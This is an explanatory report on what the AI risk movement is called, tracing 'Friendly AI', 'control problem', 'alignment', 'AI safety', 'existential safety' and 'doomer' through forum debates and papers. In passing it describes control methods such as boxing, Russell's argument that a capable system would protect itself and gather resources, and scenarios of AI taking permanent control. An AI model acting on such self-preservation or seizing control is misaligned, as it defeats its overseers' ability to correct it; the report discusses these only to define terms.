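# What to call the AI safety movement: "AI safety", "AI existential safety" and "doomer" on LessWrong and the EA Forum

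## The people being named and where their names came from

Since about 2000, a loose group of researchers, writers and donors has worked on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The group has never had a settled name. Its members have called their subject Friendly AI, the control problem, AI safety, AI alignment and AI existential safety, and other people call some of them doomers. In this report, "the movement" means everyone working to reduce that danger, whatever they call themselves.

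Much of the argument about names took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the movement's first research organisations, published many of his early essays there. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Ryan Carey set up the EA Forum, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later took it over and announced a plan to rebuild it on LessWrong's code.

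The danger itself is called existential risk, or x-risk. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* takes its definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described it as the risk of something that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a world where AI systems permanently held all the power could qualify even if no one died. In casual use, people often take the term to mean only extinction, so two people can agree that x-risk is high but have different outcomes in mind.

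p(doom) is slang built on the mathematical notation for probability. It means one person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. There is no agreed event or deadline behind the number. Someone who says 20% may mean everyone dead by 2050, while someone else with the same figure means humanity losing control at any point in the future. It works as a rough gauge of how worried a person is, and not much more.

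### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the institute set out to build a safe superintelligence itself, and only later turned to the safety problems that such a system would pose. Its first name for the work, "Friendly AI", fits the original aim because it describes a system to be built.

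*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined "Friendly AI" as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition described outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that it did not require copying human friendship instincts into a machine. He also wrote that a design could not depend on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, and that a cautious designer should assume nobody can restrain the AI by force, so safety had to depend almost entirely on the AI's goals.

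The "control problem", the name associated with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, again included restraining an AI. AI Impacts lists the book's methods. Some limit what an AI can do. "Boxing" reduces its contact with the outside world, and "stunting" restricts its access to information. Others work on its goals. In "direct specification", programmers figure out what humans value and code it in, and in "domesticity", they give the AI goals that limit what it wants to interfere with. Yudkowsky thought the phrase "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the machine were already headed the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it.

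"Alignment" came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a short Edge.org essay, explained the worry without invoking evil or conscious machines. Designers give a system a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. The score may not match what humans value, because human values are hard to pin down. A capable system will still pursue the score, and will protect itself and gather resources to do so. If the score leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme while optimising the rest. The designers would then get exactly what they asked for, as King Midas did. Russell wanted the field to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and called this task the value alignment problem.

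The spread of the phrase is fairly well documented, mostly in a chronology that the LessWrong user davidad posted in answer to the question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked the term up from Russell's essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. davidad also found "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which had 18 citations, but did not know whether Russell got it from there. Russell never used "alignment" consistently. He moved on to "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", and settled on "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book. davidad therefore judges that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI.

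MIRI switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to drafts of its research agenda that Bensinger later checked. A commenter who wrote as a MIRI insider said the institute wanted a more neutral name. "Friendly AI research" had always meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and steerable, but it sounded as though the only job was loading good values into a machine. By this account, Russell, and later Christiano, had a different idea of what "alignment" should cover, MIRI failed to coordinate with them, and the term ended up with several different definitions.

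The broadest of these definitions is on a reference page called *AI alignment*, which Yudkowsky (2015) started on 26 March 2015. It describes alignment as the overarching research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. The page was updated in January 2017, and people in a later argument could not produce the original text, so the broad definition may date from either year. Christiano had a narrower problem in mind, making sure AI systems don't competently pursue the wrong thing. In 2016 he still preferred to call this "AI control", but at some point in the next two years he renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment.

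According to davidad, the word "alignment" took off in 2018. Rohin Shah put it in the title of his newsletter in April, and that summer it appeared in the name of a new website, the AI Alignment Forum, which became the movement's main research venue. The EA Forum's wiki entry, *AI Alignment Forum*, dates the test version to 10 July and the official launch to 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented the site as a hub for technical research that would replace a smaller forum MIRI had run for two years. The site automatically copies every post and comment to LessWrong, and the two share user accounts.

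### "AI safety" and the broadening of 2015

"AI safety" is an older term, and its origin is less clear. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for a 2011 publication on "artificial intelligence safety engineering". A prize notice is weak evidence of who used a term first, but the phrase was certainly in use early. Yampolskiy proposed a scientific field devoted to creating safe machines, to supplement philosophical discussion of machine ethics, and described keeping a superintelligent agent in sealed hardware as a common theme of the research. MIRI (2014) used the phrase "AI safety engineering" that August when discussing how hard it is to verify autonomous systems.

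The best-known account of what happened next comes from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was a founding research director at the UK government's AI safety institute. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he says that the movement adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He views this as an effort to make worries about extinction respectable by broadening them to include problems like self-driving cars crashing, and gives the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example.

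Krueger thinks the effort partly worked but harmed the movement. At the institute he worked alongside another research director, Yarin Gal, who used the title of AI safety researcher but did not describe his field as "AI existential safety". Krueger says people had popularised "AI existential safety" to counter a dilution of "AI safety" that had seemed strategically useful a few years earlier. The older labels "short-term safety" and "long-term safety" were also flawed, because they implied that extinction was a distant prospect.

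Krueger is a participant interpreting other people's motives, and he words his claim that way. He cites nobody who chose "AI safety" for the reason he gives. The dates roughly fit his account. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists "Concrete Problems" under 2016, the same year it says the Obama administration took an interest and the subject became more mainstream. MIRI's 2014 discussion suggests that the mixing with ordinary engineering had begun before 2015, which is stronger evidence against a sudden change of policy than against the general drift Krueger describes.

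Safety engineers give the opposite history. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The concept later expanded to include existential risk and systemic injustices such as biased hiring software, while the threshold for harm to health dropped to include milder damage to users' emotional wellbeing. On this account, a self-driving car that doesn't crash is close to the original meaning of safety, and people worried about superintelligence helped broaden it.

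Both histories can be true, since Krueger traces a phrase that a small community used internally, while Fearnley and Habli trace a word that engineers had defined long before. But the engineers' earlier definition weakens any claim that the movement owned "safety" and then lost it.

In Krueger's chronology, "alignment" arrived at about the same time as the broadening, as a name for the specific problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue. Some people go further and call "alignment" a rebranding of AI existential safety. When a writer on the Alignment Forum did so, one commenter replied that, as far as they knew, "AI alignment" had meant existential safety from the beginning, which perhaps made it a bad term but not a rebrand. Another participant remembered Bensinger suggesting the word in an email as a replacement for "AI control". Bensinger had tied it to what Bostrom called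 the second principal-agent problem, in which a developer wants an AI to carry out the developer's wishes, so the word referred to a technical problem, which is much narrower than a movement.

The doubters seem to be right about where the word "alignment" came from. It replaces "Friendly AI" in the drafts from autumn 2014, and Krueger agrees in his sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, that people invented it to name a hard technical problem. The rebranding story fits the following years better. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, from July 2018, refers to "technical research on AI Alignment" and a few lines later describes the predecessor site as a place for "highly technical discussion of AI safety", with no sign that these were different subjects. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger reported that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential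 risk and that "AI alignment" had overtaken it. A word coined for one problem had thus become a common label for the whole field, and Krueger adds that people often used it for the community too.

### What hangs on the name

The choice of label most obviously affects who counts as a member of the group. Gal could work with Krueger under the label "AI safety" while declining "AI existential safety". Krueger quotes another researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. The results of a survey asking "AI safety researchers" for their p(doom) would depend a good deal on which of these people thought the label included them.

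How work is described also affects its funding, though the evidence for this is thinner. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, reported that Russell had received over $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project for a new centre at Berkeley, with research on value alignment among its main objectives. Russell's standing might well have won that grant under any title. Still, a funder has to say what it is paying for, and these names can cover many kinds of work. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* explains that "AI safety" often refers to existential risk, which is how that site uses it, but can also cover car accidents or harmful text from a chatbot. A donor who offers money for "AI safety" without defining it could receive proposals for any of these. The widest definition of "alignment"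 has the same problem. One critic on the Alignment Forum objected that nearly everyone in AI believes their work helps AI produce good outcomes, so nearly everyone would qualify.

Krueger describes how AI ethics people mistake the safety people for accelerationists (who want AI built faster), while accelerationists mistake them for ethicists, and both dislike them for it. Someone who fears extinction can therefore get a rebuttal aimed at content moderation. The confusion has also had political effects. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained, in a remark that Fearnley and Habli quote, that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". In Krueger's view, the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry have since used the association between "AI safety" and "wokeness" to dismiss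 concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He links this to some rebranding as "AI security", and Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute.

The forums have argued for years about which name describes the work accurately, and about whether people with a high p(doom) should accept "doomer" or resist it. A third question, about strategy as well as names, is whether the movement's fear of looking anti-technology has distorted what it does. Katja Grace examined that fear in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022). The fear has an awkward background, because the movement's early institute set out to build a superintelligence.

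## Which name fits: safety, alignment, existential safety and other proposals

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, objected that blogs such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum treated three different terms as near-synonyms. Critch (2020) defined each in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. "AI existential safety" means preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction. "AI safety" means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size. It covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligences, and existential safety is an extreme special case of it. "AI alignment" means getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Critch divides this into intent alignment, where the system tries to do so, and impact alignment, where it succeeds.

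Critch also defined two neighbouring fields. AI ethics covers the principles that developers and systems should follow, and its debates often get stuck on edge cases where people disagree. AI governance covers identifying and enforcing norms. Some forum writers used "alignment" for the much larger job of making sure the world develops and uses AI in line with human values. Critch thought governance, at least in democracies, was already about this, and suggested calling it "humanitarian AI governance".

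These distinctions affected which research looked worth doing. Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they help existential safety. He gave 8 to accountability in machine learning and 1 to preference learning, a standard alignment topic in which a system works out what a person wants. He called the scores entirely subjective, but they would make little sense to anyone who thought alignment and existential safety were the same thing.

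### The case for "existential safety"

Critch objected most clearly to the unqualified term "AI safety" in a 2020 podcast interview, which *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes at length. He said that people who feared extinction had used the term as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, because before 2018 it was hard to discuss bad outcomes from AI at all. But by 2020 he kept hearing people claim that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which would baffle anyone who builds cars. One listener called this a bait-and-switch on both people working on near-term problems and people worried about extinction.

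Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that "AI safety" should cover any safety issue, "whether the application or its impact is small or large in scope". They wanted to keep small-scale and large-scale safety connected, because a technique that keeps cars from crashing might also work on much more powerful systems, or might fail on them after giving everyone a false sense of security.

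People with quite different priorities see problems with using "AI safety" to mean existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, gives three drawbacks of linking the two. The link may exclude researchers who come to safety from other angles, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. If that is right, a separate name for the extinction problem would suit both the people focused on extinction and those with other safety concerns.

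People still use "AI safety" to refer mainly to existential risk. The EA Forum's *AI safety* topic page defines the subject as studying and reducing existential risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds a similar emphasis in Wikipedia's article, which first defines the field broadly, covering accidents and misuse, and then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

"AI existential safety" is a long name. When forum users discussed a new title for Richard Ngo's introductory series on the dangers of advanced AI, one of them relayed the objection that no field has a three-word name. Another forum user pointed out that people easily shorten the phrase to "AI safety", which also covers the safety of self-driving cars. The short form "x-safety" helps only people who already know what the x stands for. Critch, who spent years promoting "x-safety" as a replacement for "long-term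 safety", suggested "large scale risk" for everyone else.

The word "existential" is also ambiguous, and Critch used it in two ways within five months. His June 2020 paper with Krueger covered only human extinction, because people can agree fairly easily on what it is and that it would be bad. His November post widened the definition to include anything comparably bad. People could disagree even about extinction, for example about whether humanity would have died out if everyone replaced themselves with digital copies of their minds.

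This seems a smaller problem than the one it replaces, because people who disagree about whether permanent disempowerment counts as existential still agree that a car crash doesn't. Some academics have also adopted the term, including Burden and colleagues, whose history of the field uses Critch's November definition word for word.

### Three meanings of "alignment"

Krueger found that people used "alignment" to mean three things: getting AI systems to do what we want, getting them to *try* to do what we want, and the community of people trying to stop AI from causing human extinction. He wanted to keep only the second meaning, which is intent alignment. The first is open to the objection that nearly all AI research is about this, and Krueger thought "AI engineering" was a perfectly good name for it. The third suggests that intent alignment is the only way to reduce existential risk.

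Krueger gave several reasons to doubt that. A modest improvement in intent alignment might mainly make AI more useful, so that people buy more of it. Even perfect intent alignment might not be enough. He wrote that if everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, the world might end by noon, even though each person's mind would be serving that person's wishes. Governance can reduce the danger without technical work, and some technical work, such as checking whether a system is trustworthy, isn't alignment.

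Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, objected to this narrowing. In the comments, Dai quoted Yudkowsky's broad definition, that alignment covers everything needed for advanced AI to produce good outcomes. Dai also found a document in which Christiano defined alignment as building AI systems "which robustly advance human interests", and thought most of the confusion began when Christiano later narrowed the term. Dai wanted people to return to the broad sense, and to say something like "AI x-safety" where "alignment" was too likely to be misunderstood.

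Christiano disputed the history, pointing out that MIRI's 2014 research agenda defined an aligned system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and that nearly every problem people discussed as alignment concerned an AI's goals. He also thought the broad definition covered far too much, since making an AI better at politics so that it doesn't accidentally start a war would count as alignment. He argued that anyone who adopts so wide a definition can't complain when other people use "alignment" to mean anything at all.

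Christiano conceded that Yudkowsky's page was older than his own narrower usage, having first thought it came later. He still maintained only that *some* people had used the word broadly, or so vaguely that they had no agreed meaning. The two ended fairly close together on the history. The dispute matters less in practice because Christiano had already started saying "intent alignment" for the narrow sense after an earlier discussion with Dai, which prevents the misunderstanding whoever is right about 2015.

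A more substantial disagreement is about whether alignment is enough for existential safety. Critch compares the problem to pollution. Nobody wants dirty air, but each driver gets the benefit of a trip while the harm is spread over everyone else. AI systems that each serve their own user faithfully could cause similar harm on a larger scale and destroy conditions that humans need to survive. Critch also expected companies to solve the problem of aligning one system with one user anyway, because they can't sell a powerful product that won't do what the customer wants. Progress on that problem could then move AI out of the laboratory before anyone had worked out what would happen when many such systems interact.

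Christiano replied to Critch that alignment reduces the danger directly, because AI systems are less likely to competently pursue things nobody wants if developers can control what those systems are trying to do. He added that the same methods could also help firms and governments, which already exist to coordinate people. Critch answered that giving every individual more power doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and could speed up a destructive outcome by adding political instability and competitive pressure. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure to causes other than a system misaligned with its users or creators.

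They mostly disagreed about the relative size of different risks, which terminology can't settle. Although Krueger co-wrote the paper, he did not share Critch's confidence in commercial incentives. He doubted that companies would solve intent alignment well enough or soon enough, which was partly why he focused on it. But he still wanted separate names for intent alignment and existential safety. Someone who thinks the first is the best way to achieve the second still needs to be able to distinguish them.

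Krueger returned to the word "alignment" in 2026, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, after it had gone mainstream. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate a list of fruit with a cleverly arranged prompt, but it didn't follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned it into a usable product, and AI researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger thinks this usage now makes AI look safer than it is. When a company calls a model aligned, it usually means that the model seems aligned to its developers, who have no convincing proof. The label may fit a tool that waits for each instruction, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to give lasting control to an agent that acts on its own. An AI could also be well aligned with a company that cares about profit, or with people planning a coup.

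### Objections to "safety", and to "alignment"

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers "alignment" to "safety" because a useless AI is safe. He worried that the word "safety" would lead researchers to build something too weak to matter, argue that it counted as advanced AI, and think they had succeeded. He thinks the goal is for AI to produce a near-optimal long-term future, and not killing everybody is one part of that. He also disliked the suggestion that safety means never taking a risk.

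When Soares does call an advanced AI "safe", he means that deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He reasons that a team that reached this threshold with an AI powerful enough to end the period of acute danger would have solved most of the problem and could make the risk much lower. The threshold may be a sensible research milestone, but "safe" is a very misleading word for it. EA Forum users discussed a milder case, an AI that would certainly never conquer humanity but killed thousands of people a year. One commenter said people would rightly feel misled if someone declared an AI safe while it was killing people every day.

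Yudkowsky objected on his 2015 reference page about alignment that nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. Staying up is part of building a bridge, and he thought that building an AI should likewise include pointing it in a good direction. The comparison is a good warning against adding safety at the end, but it helps less in choosing a name. Bridge engineers do have safety margins and inspectors, and if the work is simply part of building AI well, Krueger's "AI engineering" fits it better than "alignment" does.

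One EA Forum author argued instead for "safety" over "alignment", because people disagree too deeply about ethics for there to be a single set of human values to align an AI with. The author thought that even many utilitarians would not want an AI aligned only with utilitarianism, and cited a Twitter poll the author had run in which about 70% voted no. The author thought that aligning an AI with its designer's intent didn't help either, because developers apply a general-purpose system to many different jobs. Since people want to keep control of their future, the author suggested "AI safety" for the field and "AI control" for the technical problem. A commenter replied that control means humans can still restrain or restrict a system, while alignment means the system produces the outcomes its creators want.

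This argument works against "value alignment", but it barely applies to intent alignment, which requires no agreement about ethics. It also doesn't solve the car-crash problem.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism" and smaller proposals

Yudkowsky's blunter alternative was "AI notkilleveryoneism". He told the news site Semafor that "you want different names" for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly (Albergotti 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*). He suspected that people who worked on bias were deliberately broadening every term for anti-extinction work to kill it off, though he called this a guess. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Semafor that foundational work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had recently tried to narrow it.

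The great advantage of "notkilleveryoneism" is that it is very hard to dilute, since nobody could easily stretch it to cover biased lending. One Alignment Forum commenter predicted that people would water down any mainstream term for catastrophe and end up applying "catastrophic risk" to accidents with dozens of deaths.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" did not become the general name, probably in part because it sounds like a joke, which makes it awkward on a grant application or a government building. Even MIRI (2023), in a post introducing an "AI notkilleveryoneism" problem, immediately added "(alignment)" in brackets. The term may also be inaccurate. One forum commenter urged people not to talk about killing literally everyone unless they were confident that misaligned AI would do that, and many people in the movement are more worried about a permanent loss of control. A LessWrong critic called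 the term unsuitable and noted that few people had adopted it.

An early public use of "AI accident" came in 2012, when the philosopher Huw Price quoted the technology investor Jaan Tallinn as saying that, in pessimistic moments, he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later defined accidents as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Critch and Krueger point out that this definition leaves out people who deploy destructive AI on purpose.

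"AGI safety" limits the field to one technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. When Ngo's readers debated his title, one argument for "AGI safety" was that AGI would be such a big deal that people would assume the speaker meant existential safety. The counterargument was that AGI could also cause medium-sized disasters. A researcher who uses the term accepts that if a murderer deliberately used an AGI to kill everyone, that would still count as successful "AGI safety". He compares it with "nuclear weapons safety", which doesn't cover an authorised launch.

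A LessWrong commenter on Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* preferred the movement's original name, "friendliness", arguing that an ant needs a human to be kind to ants but doesn't need the human to share its goals.

### "AI security"

In March 2024 a White House advisory committee held a panel on what "AI safety" should include. One attendee told Albergotti there was concern that the broad definition mixed political subjects such as content moderation with less political ones such as bioweapons, and that "AI safety" could come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

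That is close to the attack Krueger describes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He thinks it was easier to make because early safety work on language models focused on racial and gender bias, even though later studies found that models were biased against conservatives. He isn't sure how well the attack worked.

The name "AI security", which Krueger links to that attack, avoids one association but usually suggests an adversary, such as a hacker, a spy or a terrorist. It fits best where a person intends harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats the two as distinct fields, and one of its descriptions of safety is the prevention of *unintentional* harm to life or critical systems. By that description, an AI that nobody attacked but that pursues the wrong goal because of how its developers trained it is a safety problem, and it is the problem the movement has worried about most.

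### Four names on four cases

The table applies four of the names to hard cases. "AI safety" has its broad sense here, preventing any harm from AI systems.

| Case | AI safety | Intent alignment | AI existential safety | AI notkilleveryoneism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car crashes | Failure | Usually not a failure: the car was trying to drive properly | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
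| A murderer uses an obedient AI to kill everyone | Failure, unless the speaker excludes deliberate misuse | Success: the AI did what its operator wanted | Failure | Failure |
| Governments sign a treaty banning superintelligence | Part of the work | Not part of the work | Part of the work | Part of the work |
| A company builds a harmless but useless AI | Success | Depends: an AI that tries and fails is aligned, one that ignores its operator isn't | No danger from this AI, no protection from others | No danger from this AI, no protection from others |

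The most alarming result is in the murderer's row, where an AI that does what a murderer wants counts as intent-aligned. This isn't a flaw in the concept, which describes the relationship between one system and its operator, but it makes "alignment" a poor name for a movement that wants everyone to survive. The treaty row also counts against the name, since someone campaigning for a ban may do no alignment work at all. "AI safety" handles both cases reasonably well, but it also covers the car, and the useless machine counts as fully safe, as Soares feared.

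The last two names agree in every row but differ on a fifth case, in which AI systems take permanent control and leave some people alive. Critch's November definition covers that outcome if it is bad enough, but under "notkilleveryoneism", taken literally, it would be a success. For the movement as a whole, then, "AI existential safety" describes the aim best, and "intent alignment" names one technical problem within it.

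Nobody appears to have published a public survey or message test that compares these labels with one another or with "doomer". One person in the discussion of Ngo's title warned that including "extinction" would use up "weirdness points". That may be true, but it is an insider's guess. A good test would ask people what they think an "AI existential safety" organisation does, as well as whether they like the name, since a label can be popular because people misunderstand it.

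## Whether to accept the word "doomer"

Journalists and critics usually call the movement's members doomers when they want a short name. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes "AI doomerism" as part of a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviews a sceptic about where he thinks the real risks lie. Both could assume readers would recognise the word, but people use it for at least four different views.

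In the mildest sense of the word, a doomer thinks that AI could plausibly cause human extinction and that preventing this is worth some sacrifice. By that standard, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are doomers. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A large share of AI researchers would qualify too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 of them in 2024, and Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

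Other people reserve "doomer" for someone who thinks extinction is probable. Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues at MIRI think so, but they still think extinction is worth trying to prevent. In arguments about climate change, the word often means someone who thinks it's too late to do anything. Few people think this about AI, but anyone who knows the word from climate politics could easily assume that AI doomers have given up.

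People also apply the word to anyone who wants to slow or stop AI, which is an opinion about policy and doesn't imply any particular estimate of the risk. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone. She wants governments to ban superintelligence because that is far more risk than she would accept from any other technology. Tom puts the chance at 80% but opposes a ban because he expects it to push the research into secret military programmes. Only Tom is a doomer if the word means someone who thinks extinction is probable, and only Maya is if it means someone who wants to stop AI. A reporter who calls them both doomers doesn't tell readers that they disagree about a ban.

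Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested more exact terms. Someone with a p(doom) below 2% would be an "AGI risk fractionalist". From there to about 20% a person would be "AGI-wary", from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above that "AGI-grim". He proposed other words, such as "AGI eventualist", for opinions about whether and when to build AGI. Maya would be AGI-wary, and Tom would be on the border between AGI-alarmed and AGI-grim. This describes them much better than "doomer" does, but the terms haven't caught on, and "fractionalist" is hard to understand without a definition. It's easier to state a person's p(doom) and the policy they support, as in "5%, and wants a ban".

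Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is a real example of the mismatch. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The higher figure comes from a post explaining why he was *not* as much of a doomer as some people. In autumn 2026 he also argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that AI companies should stop now whatever their rivals do, and that worried employees should resign. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, agreed with him about this but disagreed a good deal about the danger, and thought AI had no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years.

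### Ruby's case against the word

A LessWrong user named Ruby argued that "doomer" is, on balance, an unhelpful term that makes people think less clearly. Ruby drew on an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who thought that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity, which is why discussions of politics and religion go so badly. A belief about AI should change when the evidence does. Ruby worried that calling someone a doomer turns "given what I've seen, I believe this" into a fact about what kind of person they are.

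Ruby thought this would also make the disagreement more tribal. People tend to share the beliefs of those around them, so the more worried and the less worried about AI already form clusters, and naming a cluster makes it easier to treat as a team. People were already starting to call the opposing team "Foomers".

One commenter replied that social media causes the tribalism. The commenter argued that sites where people share posts with their followers would produce hostile camps even if nobody said "doomer", so avoiding the word would have a negligible effect. That is probably right about Twitter, but it is less convincing about a conversation between colleagues, where word choice is one of the few things the speakers control.

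Another commenter said that every label for a group loses detail. Ruby answered that "rationalist" and "effective altruist" are different, because people chose those names for themselves and the names cover a broad outlook. "Doomer" refers to a fairly narrow prediction, and people can change their minds about it often as evidence comes in. This seems to be the strongest part of the case against the word. A person can stay an effective altruist for decades without ignoring evidence, but someone whose p(doom) never moved while AI changed this much would need to explain why.

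Ruby also objected that outsiders apply the word, often as an insult. It sounds like "boomer", as in "OK boomer", the phrase younger people use to dismiss older ones. Ruby included examples from Twitter, and had the impression that people who fit the description seldom used it about themselves. Ruby admitted this could be because people surrounded by others who agree with them don't need a word for what they all believe.

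Habryka disagreed about who was using the word. He said people at Constellation (a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers) and Open Philanthropy (a major funder of the movement) quite commonly used "doomer" to refer to a real cluster of views, often without meaning it as an insult. Ruby hadn't known this, and decided that such people were the post's main audience. They still wanted a productive conversation and had picked up the word as it spread. Habryka's reply weakens the claim that "doomer" is an insult, but the people he described are also the most likely to stop using it if asked.

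The name-calling goes in both directions. A commenter on Ruby's post imagined critics replying that the movement had started it by calling them "AI risk deniers", though the commenter could recall only one specific episode. In another LessWrong thread, people looked for a name for those who expect AI to go well. One person wanted a short, catchy name "with exactly the same level of implied respect" as "doomer". The suggestions included "AI maniacs", "AI fanatics" and "Mary Sues", after the implausibly perfect characters of amateur fiction, which suggests that people thought "doomer" implied little respect.

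Ruby thought the movement could reclaim the word "doomer", and compared it with "rats", a nickname for rationalists that is no longer very insulting. But Ruby's argument about identity implies that making "doomer" friendly would not solve the identity problem, and could make it worse if people grew fond of belonging to the group.

Finally, people disagree about what the word means. Ruby began writing assuming that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. That is a small sample, but the word's meaning also varies in public use.

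### "AI pessimist" and the need for some name

Ruby preferred exact descriptions, such as "people who assign 80+% to doom", and thought the extra length might even help by discouraging talk about people when it would be better to talk about arguments. As shorter terms, Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks bad outcomes are quite likely, and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks them likely enough to worry about.

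A commenter pointed out that "AI pessimist" would also cover the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry who are scathing about the extinction argument. Many people hold similar views. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by internetofbugs, separates "Skeptics" from "Doomers" and puts its author among the Skeptics, who object to harms that AI is already causing, such as disinformation and faulty facial recognition. These Skeptics are surely pessimistic about AI too.

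"Optimist" is no better as the opposite of "doomer". Another LessWrong user claimed to be an AI optimist because they thought a treaty against superintelligence was quite achievable, and observed that some people who expect AI to wipe out humanity could also call themselves optimists, because they would welcome it. Forum users have also suggested "AI prepper", but that sounds like someone stocking a bunker to survive the disaster, when most of the movement is trying to prevent it.

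Some people use "doomer" to describe more than a forecast. One commenter used it for a cluster of beliefs associated with LessWrong and MIRI, only one of which was pessimism, and considered saying "MIRI-style pessimist" instead. Ruby's substitutes don't convey the other beliefs, and neither would a p(doom) figure, since two people can reach 50% by completely different arguments.

The bluntest reply came from a critic of the movement, who said that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year promoting a significant political programme, so others were bound to talk about it and would need a word for it. People had told the critic that "AI safety" now meant a different group, and "notkilleveryoneism" hadn't caught on. The critic saw a choice between an inaccurate word and a rude one, and chose the rude one, "doomer". The critic promised to switch if the movement ever agreed on a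 name and used it.

This is a fair complaint about names for the group, and the movement bears some of the responsibility. But it doesn't justify using "doomer" just to describe a belief or a policy, because a writer can say "she thinks AI will probably kill everyone" or "he wants a ban on superintelligence" without an agreed name for the group.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) uses "AI Doomers" for much the same reason: it is the only widely understood name. Landau-Taylor regrets being rude, and adds that some members of the movement have adopted the name for want of a better one. Landau-Taylor argues that the movement brought about what it feared by telling people that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful, which inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories. Landau-Taylor expected its members to repeat the mistake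 by persuading governments to develop AI for military use.

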